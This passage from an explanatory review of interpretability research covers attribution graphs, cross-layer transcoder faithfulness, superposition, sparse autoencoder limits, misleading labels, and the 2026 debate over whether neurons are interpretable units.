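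Holding these quantities fixed also makes the influence between features linear. Attention now copies fixed proportions of a vector from one position to another, and normalisation divides by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, because the researchers have replaced or frozen the others. Attribution patching, by contrast, has to approximate a nonlinear response with a linear one.

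The graph contains four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the gaps that the researchers added back. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

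Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{dec,s}$ is what it writes at each layer, and $W_{enc,t}$ is what the target reads. The matrix $J$ maps a vector from the source's position and layer to the target's, summing over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One edge between two features can therefore combine routes through many heads. Routes through other features appear as separate edges.

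The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, which is its value before the threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from features about Texas, 1.5 from features about capitals and 0.5 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 5, with 60% from the Texas features, 30% from the capitals features and 10% from the error node. The Texas and capitals contributions can be traced further back, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so the last 10% is unexplained.

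### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers computed the graph, looked at text that activates each feature, and sorted the features by hand into groups called supernodes, with names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The features in a "say" group push the model towards outputting a particular word or type of word next, whereas those in the "capital" group represent the concept. The features within a group are not identical. One of the Texas features, for instance, responds to text about the state's law and government.

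In the simplified graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" leads to "say Austin". A second path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also contains direct edges from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut.

All of this describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it in Haiku itself by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting the features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

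The researchers then tried to change the state. The same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" gave a matching graph, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland graph, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, but the researchers had to inject the new features more strongly when those features didn't represent a US state.

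The swap is good evidence that Haiku represents the state separately from the city and uses it to choose the capital. It is much weaker evidence about which features belong in the Texas node, because the researchers changed a whole group of features at once. Changing a slightly different group might have produced the same answer.

### Turning the graph into a picture

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, as in the 60%, 30% and 10% above. If $A$ now stands for the table of these shares, the total influence of each node on every other, along routes of any length, is

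$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If the output gets half its input from the "Austin" feature in the earlier example, the Texas features have an influence of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$ along that route. The algorithm keeps nodes in order of influence until they account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

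For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the graph changes with the node threshold. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

These figures show no natural cut-off, and other researchers have set theirs differently. For example, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) kept features that explained 80% of the contribution to the output and edges that accounted for 95% of the total effect.

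By default, an attribution graph leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of a Jordan prompt alone would have left them out.

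A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and grouping reduces these to the few boxes in a published diagram. The researchers group features that share a property relevant to the prompt. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers group them because the word starts with D. A group for Michael Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of forming groups and found none that worked in every case.

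Lindsey and colleagues also chose not to measure how much of the answer the final diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. As a precaution, however, they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not redraw a group to suit the result.

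Several researchers have since automated the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by comparing how they activate across additional prompts. It also adds a control that the hand-made groups lacked, repeating each intervention on a random set of features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. If the random set changed the answer just as much, the label would not explain the intervention's effect.

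*ADAG* (2026) clusters features into groups, called supernodes, by what drives them and what they contribute to, so features with opposite effects on the output tend to be in different groups. It acknowledges that nobody could say in advance what makes a good supernode, so it bases its measures of quality on how the researchers want to use the graphs.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group the 50 most influential features, assign the rest in batches of 50 and then refine the result. The model is instructed to produce a "cohesive attribution graph", leave weak or isolated features ungrouped, and make each group feel connected to at least one other. These rules are sensible for a readable diagram, but they are partly why the diagram looks connected, so its appearance can't count as evidence that the computation is so neatly connected.

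*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that handles images as well as text, and human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph by hand.

### How well the graph matches the model

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of errors. The completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs come from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter, counting only influence that can be traced back to the prompt. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built with the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39% of the influence on the output could not be traced to the prompt and counted as error. A graph of the same prompt built with per-layer transcoders of the same total size scored 0.78 and 0.37. On average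 over a set of test prompts, switching to the cross-layer design improved the scores more than any other change to the method.

Error nodes can also hide everything researchers want to trace. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source.

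Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and by their own account even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas graph is therefore a favourable example, and a graph for a new prompt is likely to be less readable.

To check the edges more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, using the original 18-layer model, and measured the effects on downstream features. The predicted influences and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched.

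Part of that agreement is built into the method. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers must choose a range of layers in which to change its output. They hold all MLP outputs within that range at values computed beforehand, and they keep attention frozen throughout. The direct effect of one feature on the next then follows from the same fixed weights that defined the edge, so it is almost bound to appear. Effects further along the path are more informative. If feature A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will weaken B more or less automatically, but C may or may not weaken. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's final answer, such as the change from Austin to Sacramento, the most important check.

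The researchers also chose settings that produced larger effects. Setting a feature to zero often failed to change the prediction, so they multiplied its value by a negative number instead. They also typically tried many layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They suspect strong interventions are necessary because their features only partly capture the real mechanisms.

An arithmetic example shows that experiments can agree with a graph only in part. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These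 results support the separation into two kinds of path better than they support the account of what the last-digit path computes.

The most demanding comparison applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, so a claim about two neighbouring steps is safer than one about a long chain.

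Later research on image generators supports the view that the edges carry real information. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which features to change to correct a model's tendency to give an object a default colour. On SD3.5-medium, changing features chosen from the attribution graph corrected the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. But the changes chosen from the graph still destroyed a third of the objects.

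### Why attention moved where it did

Because the method freezes the attention patterns, the graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". Induction heads can supply the missing "Sally". Haiku's attribution graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output. Those edges are correct, but they don't show that the model picked the word by matching one "Aunt" with the other.

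The same thing happened when Haiku was given three options for the year the Second World War ended and chose the right one. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the words after "(B)", but it did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers had to look separately for features that mark a correct answer, and they could only guess how these affect attention.

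Older methods are better at tracing what determines attention. In the indirect object identification circuit, path patching into the Name Movers' queries revealed that the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend. An attribution graph with frozen attention would omit this step, showing a path from the name "Mary" to the answer but not how the model ruled out "John".

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. Features contribute to both the query and the key, so an attention score can be split into contributions from pairs of features, as *Circuit Tracing* had already outlined. For "Aunt Sally", the decisive pair might be a feature that marks the current word as "Aunt" and a feature at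 "Sally" that marks the previous word as "Aunt".

If 100 features are active at each position, a single attention head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions, and the behaviour may be spread over several heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for a few readable components in the space that queries and keys share. It still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Many graphs don't include such an explanation. For example, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* both compute their edges with attention frozen.

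### Shortcuts past real steps

Attention is a known gap in an attribution graph, but another problem is harder to notice. A transcoder may reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism from the layer's own, and the graph will then show a complete and plausible path that the model doesn't use.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that returns the absolute value of each input. The layer uses two neurons per input to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The transcoder found this solution when trained on random inputs. When 5% of the training data was a single repeated example, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, the transcoder learned an extra feature for that example, although the layer treats it like any other. Using one feature instead of three lowers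 the sparsity penalty.

Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how each output responds to a small change in each input. This left some other features slightly distorted. He describes the work as preliminary, and it covers a single layer.

A cross-layer transcoder has more room for such errors, because an early feature can write a later layer's output directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at ICML 2026, argues that the training loss encourages this. Lange and colleagues describe the experiments in a post with the same title on the forum LessWrong. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

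$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer does the XOR comparisons, and a single neuron in the second layer checks whether both came out true. Removing that neuron breaks the network, so the second step is real.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. It had learned eight first-layer features that work as a lookup table and write the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps.

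Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the joined output vectors in the sparsity penalty. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$. If nine separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 9. An early feature that replaces later ones therefore incurs a smaller penalty, and the loss has no term that favors keeping the intermediate steps.

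The predicted pattern also appears in language models. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, nearly all the contribution to the answer in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth.

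The two kinds of graph can also support opposite conclusions. Gemma-2-2B can recite the MIT licence, a standard software licence in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph shows general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features that promote forms of "sell". The cross-layer graph shows little besides a lookup from the licence's own words. Lange and colleagues found that the verb features activated as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and did not activate on any of 20 controls. Weakening these features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence.

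That makes it likely that the model uses the verb features, but it doesn't show which graph is correct for the licence. Lange and colleagues concede that the model may have memorised the text. If it did, the per-layer graph would contain steps the model doesn't perform.

The same bias makes the direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the Dallas graph hard to interpret. Haiku may have memorised the link, as Lindsey and colleagues suppose, or the transcoder may have compressed several steps into one. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar risk in the Copenhagen example, where the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers and the cross-layer graph did not. The bias gives no reason to doubt the Texas step, because skipping only removes steps, and the swap confirmed that step in the real model.

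Readers of the LessWrong post questioned how much the toy result matters. One asked for inputs on which the substitute and the original give different answers, and said that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange thought the test was worth trying but rejected that criterion, because two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different. Another reader suggested that the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange replied that this was the point, because the loss makes transcoders systematically miss middle-layer features, and added that more case studies were under way.

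Lange and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be penalising the output vector for each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs nine times the penalty of writing to one. They had not tested this when they wrote the post. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3, a family of open models, reported little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

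## Are the nodes of a traced pathway natural units?

The nodes are usually attention heads and whole layers in patching studies, and learned features in attribution graphs. Other researchers trace pathways through single neurons, and some have begun to look for units in the weights. Each choice gives a different diagram of the same network, so a pathway can be a discrete part of the network only if its nodes are more than a convenient way of dividing the network.

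### Neurons and superposition

The architecture fixes the boundary of each neuron, because each one applies its nonlinear function to its own sum, separately from its neighbours. Researchers can therefore identify neurons without training a tool to find them. The residual stream has no built-in parts of this kind. A researcher could rotate its axes and adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave exactly as before.

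Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it difficult to treat them as natural units. The standard example is InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues described it in *Zoom In*, where they also showed a circuit in which a car detector appeared to pass its signal to a group of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They suggested that the network was storing "car" in neurons it mainly used for something else, and called this superposition.

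The hypothesis relies on the fact that a layer with 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network gives each concept its own direction and the directions overlap slightly, it can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts.

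Suppose the five directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and a later layer reads each concept by measuring how far the activation points in its direction. When only "dog" is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the reading for each neighbouring concept is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$. A threshold of 0.5 removes these false readings. But if both neighbours are active at strength 1 and "dog" is inactive, the reading for "dog" is $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62$, and the later layer wrongly detects a dog. The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together, as seems plausible for cars and dogs.

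Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Many researchers overlook this distinction, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. For example, one concept might activate two neurons equally, while another raises the first neuron and lowers the second by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere, and rotating the axes by 45° recovers a separate unit for each. Under superposition, no rotation can give every concept its own unit, because there are more concepts than axes.

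If superposition is common, neurons make poor nodes, and this possibility led much of the field to look for units that combine many neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding such units is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

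where $f$ lists how active each feature is and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The numbers $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constants that training also adjusts. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

with every feature direction held at length 1. As in a transcoder's training, the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features at a time. The difference is that an autoencoder rebuilds the activation it was given instead of predicting a layer's output.

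The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary has, usually many more than the layer has neurons, and this choice affects what the features mean. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger dictionary, an effect called feature splitting. One of the three responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and another to strings that decode to ordinary text. Feature splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail.

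Absorption is a more serious problem because a feature that appears to track a single concept can miss some instances of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found features that seemed to mark words beginning with a particular letter but did not activate on some of them. A feature for "begins with S" did not activate on "short", which had a separate feature in the dictionary.

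The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the word's meaning. A dictionary with a feature for each would activate both at 1, for a penalty of 2. A dictionary with a single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same vector by activating it at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which lowers the penalty by about 30%. The general feature for an initial S then no longer fires on "short". In an attribution graph, the path for "short" would have no node for the initial letter, even if the model used that letter exactly as it does for other words.

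In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries converge on one set of units by inserting features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction by adding missing information, which showed that small dictionaries are incomplete. Others duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had and could replace its existing features.

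The same researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary to see whether those features had parts, and many did. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. If the large dictionary had found the smallest units, its features should not have broken down further. Leask and colleagues concluded that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task or look for units some other way.

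Their result still allows "Einstein" and "scientist" to both correspond to real patterns of activation, just as a city and a street are both real places. But the number of nodes on a path depends on the size of the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues partly address splitting by grouping Haiku's several Texas features into one box, but they do this by hand, with the prompt in mind.

Enthusiasm for learned dictionaries has also faded for practical reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that by 2024 and 2025, different teams that mapped the same model had reported different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford University, points out that sparse autoencoders do worse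 than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. Poor performance on such tasks is weaker evidence about natural units than the dictionary experiments are, because a tool can find real units and still steer a model poorly.

### How labels mislead

Whatever kind of unit researchers use, they have to decide what it stands for. They commonly do this by running a large body of text or images through the network, collecting the examples that activate the unit most strongly, and looking for what those examples share.

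Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset used to interpret it. Their paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that Google released in 2018. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in each of several datasets, including Wikipedia and questions from Quora. People who read the top sentences from one dataset often saw a clear pattern, but they saw a different, equally clear pattern for the same neuron in the next dataset. The same happened with combinations of neurons.

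The researchers attributed much of the illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences that lie close together tend to have similar content. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore lie near one edge of that region and resemble one another, whether or not the direction has a meaning of its own. BERT is an old and small model, but in any model, a researcher who labels a unit from its top examples has to check the label on other datasets and on examples that activate the unit only moderately.

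Researchers who study image models can also use feature visualisation. They start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible, which produces a picture of what the unit supposedly detects. *Zoom In* relied heavily on such pictures.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that feature visualisations no longer showed what a unit normally responds to. They added a small detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that visualisation produces. The unit still responded normally to photographs, but the detector switched it to a separate signal for synthetic images, so the visualisation showed whatever the researchers had chosen. Nobody had altered InceptionV1 in this way, so the demonstration proves only that a visualisation can be unrelated to a unit's normal role. But Geirhos and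 colleagues also found that unaltered networks process visualisations differently from photographs through many of their layers, which is a reason to distrust visualisations of InceptionV1 too.

A label based on a neuron's top examples can also mislead, because the examples show what makes the neuron fire but not what it passes on, and a pathway depends on both. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One neuron fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at these inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

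### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argued in a long essay that researchers were wrong to give up on neurons. He co-authored *Zoom In* and helped find the evidence for superposition that he now rejects.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, returns to both InceptionV1 examples. He now calls 4e:55 a V-shape neuron, because a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle share a pointed outline. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames activate the neuron and rounded shapes lower its activation.

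These extra images matter more than the new name, because "V-shape", unlike "cat or car", gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table. But "V-shape" is broad enough to be stretched to fit many collections of images, and it is less obvious how it covers the cat legs in the original description. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share.

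Cammarata disputes the car-and-dog circuit for a different reason. Superposition requires a later neuron to recover "car" from the combination of dog neurons, and he says that none does. He also says he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. If he is correct, the example that introduced superposition never showed it, although superposition may still occur in other networks.

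He proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the mixtures that remain. In this process, a neuron starts to detect related patterns as it learns. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated. *I Can See Everything*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts how Cammarata found a neuron in another language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the web addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

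The two hypotheses make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a network that runs short of neurons should pack unrelated things together. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with an improved architecture, varying their size by a factor of up to 300. He found that the smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones split these into specific cars. He also reports that the improved architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original, without a change in model size or training data. This is his best evidence that arbitrary mixtures are avoidable, but it comes from image models and depends on judgements about what counts as easy to interpret.

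### What the audits counted

For language models, the essay's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It concerns "neuron poles", which need some explanation. In most current language models, a neuron's activation is a product of two terms:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}^{\top} x)\,(w_{\text{up}}^{\top} x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive values almost unchanged and nearly blocks large negative ones, so the first term works as a gate. The second term can have either sign, so the neuron can fire strongly in a positive or a negative direction, each of which is called a pole.

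Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says his team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately is reasonable if the two directions have separate functions, but it makes the neuron look more like a single unit than it is. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main function and the two poles of each neuron are independent, only $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of neurons would have one main function at each pole.

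The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be for the auditor to count it. One neuron in the essay responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to voyages in general and steam engines. Cammarata considers these related, but a stricter auditor might count them as several jobs. Some apparent extra jobs came from the auditing tool, which used only the preceding text and so didn't show that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In the smaller sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. He treats any single score as a rough guide and says he included one because early readers wanted a number.

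A second comparison has attracted more attention, perhaps because it seems to show the same model becoming easier to interpret. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

The two figures measure different things. In the 2023 project *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues), GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the researchers scored the predictions against the real values. The 1.7% are the neurons that scored at least 0.7 on a mixture of their strongest passages and random ones. A score of 0.7 corresponds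 to explaining about half of the variation. On random passages alone, the share was about 0.2%.

The 2026 figure is the share of neurons that a researcher working with modern AI tools judged to have one main meaning. The random sample of 500 is large enough, with a margin of error of only about four percentage points. But a neuron can meet this standard and still fire at strengths that no short description predicts. Some of the rise must come from better explanations, which supports Cammarata's view that weak tools made neurons look worse than they are, but some must come from the easier standard, and the published numbers don't separate the two. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, where the model has changed as well.

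### The objections and the technical paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that a description may capture some of what a neuron does but miss a role it plays only in combination with others. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

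Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. His figure doesn't contradict the audits, because researchers can name what most neurons respond to without knowing how the network combines them. The essay includes a demonstration with 18 neurons concerning *The Lion King*, but its percentages describe individual neurons.

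Cammarata had called the essay a working hypothesis and promised a technical paper. Goodfire published it on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, study a different model from the essay's main audit, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts. (Curt Tigges, the paper's first author, was also one of the researchers who found that sparse autoencoders don't give canonical units.)

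The paper answers the complaint about loose definitions by classifying a neuron mainly by its computational role. For each of a neuron's strong activations, it traces which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later neurons use its output, then groups similar cases into "modes". Activations on very different texts can belong to the same mode. Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. The paper concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and an appendix discusses a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

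This definition is better than shared subject matter for tracing pathways. It also makes the nodes depend on the edges, because attribution between neurons determines how many functions each neuron is counted as having. Any error in the tracing could therefore change that count.

The paper also tests whether descriptions predict behaviour, which the essay's audit figures can't establish. AI agents write a description of each neuron, and a separate model uses it to predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage. The model is right 95% of the time when the alternative is random text. This is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American places" would separate most passages about Colorado from random text. Predicting activations token by token is harder. To test this, the researchers ablate a neuron, substitute simulated activations, and measure how much of the damage this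 repairs. Where neurons fire strongly, the simulation repairs 73% of the damage they consider restorable. The agents can also write text that activates neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

This works best for strong activations, so it matters whether the weak ones can be ignored. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on each forward pass, the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons exert most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activation range. This result doesn't rule out Nanda's worry, however, because the loss is averaged over ordinary text, and a rare but important behaviour would hardly affect it.

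*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether this sparsity holds in 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Pathways may therefore be harder to draw in larger models, even if individual neurons are easier to name. The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept also looks less typical beside the Gemma figures, although their model has a different design and they did not alter an additional expert that processes every token.

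Shone and Dunlap, who did their research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, support the case for neurons with evidence from neurons' outputs. A neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so it can push only in one direction or its opposite. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This does not show whether it contributes different concepts on different occasions. They also found that changing one fact usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. A single neuron may therefore be a readable node but only part of a step. In *Part 2*, they report that individual neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

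The choice of test data remains a problem for all of these results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that researchers wanted interpretability partly to predict what models do in situations nobody has seen. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in such situations, as BERT's labels failed when the dataset changed. Readability doesn't establish that a feature is a natural unit either, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce readable features.

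Even so, the evidence from 2026 has weakened the old reason for excluding neurons from diagrams. The network itself defines where each neuron begins and ends, and many neurons have a main role that can be described. It is still unclear whether their activity outside that role is noise or part of the mechanism, and a diagram that gives each neuron a single clean label would leave that activity out.

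### Curved representations

Neurons write along single directions, and dictionaries describe activations as sums of single directions. Some information doesn't have that shape. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0, an idealised version places day $d$ at

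$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

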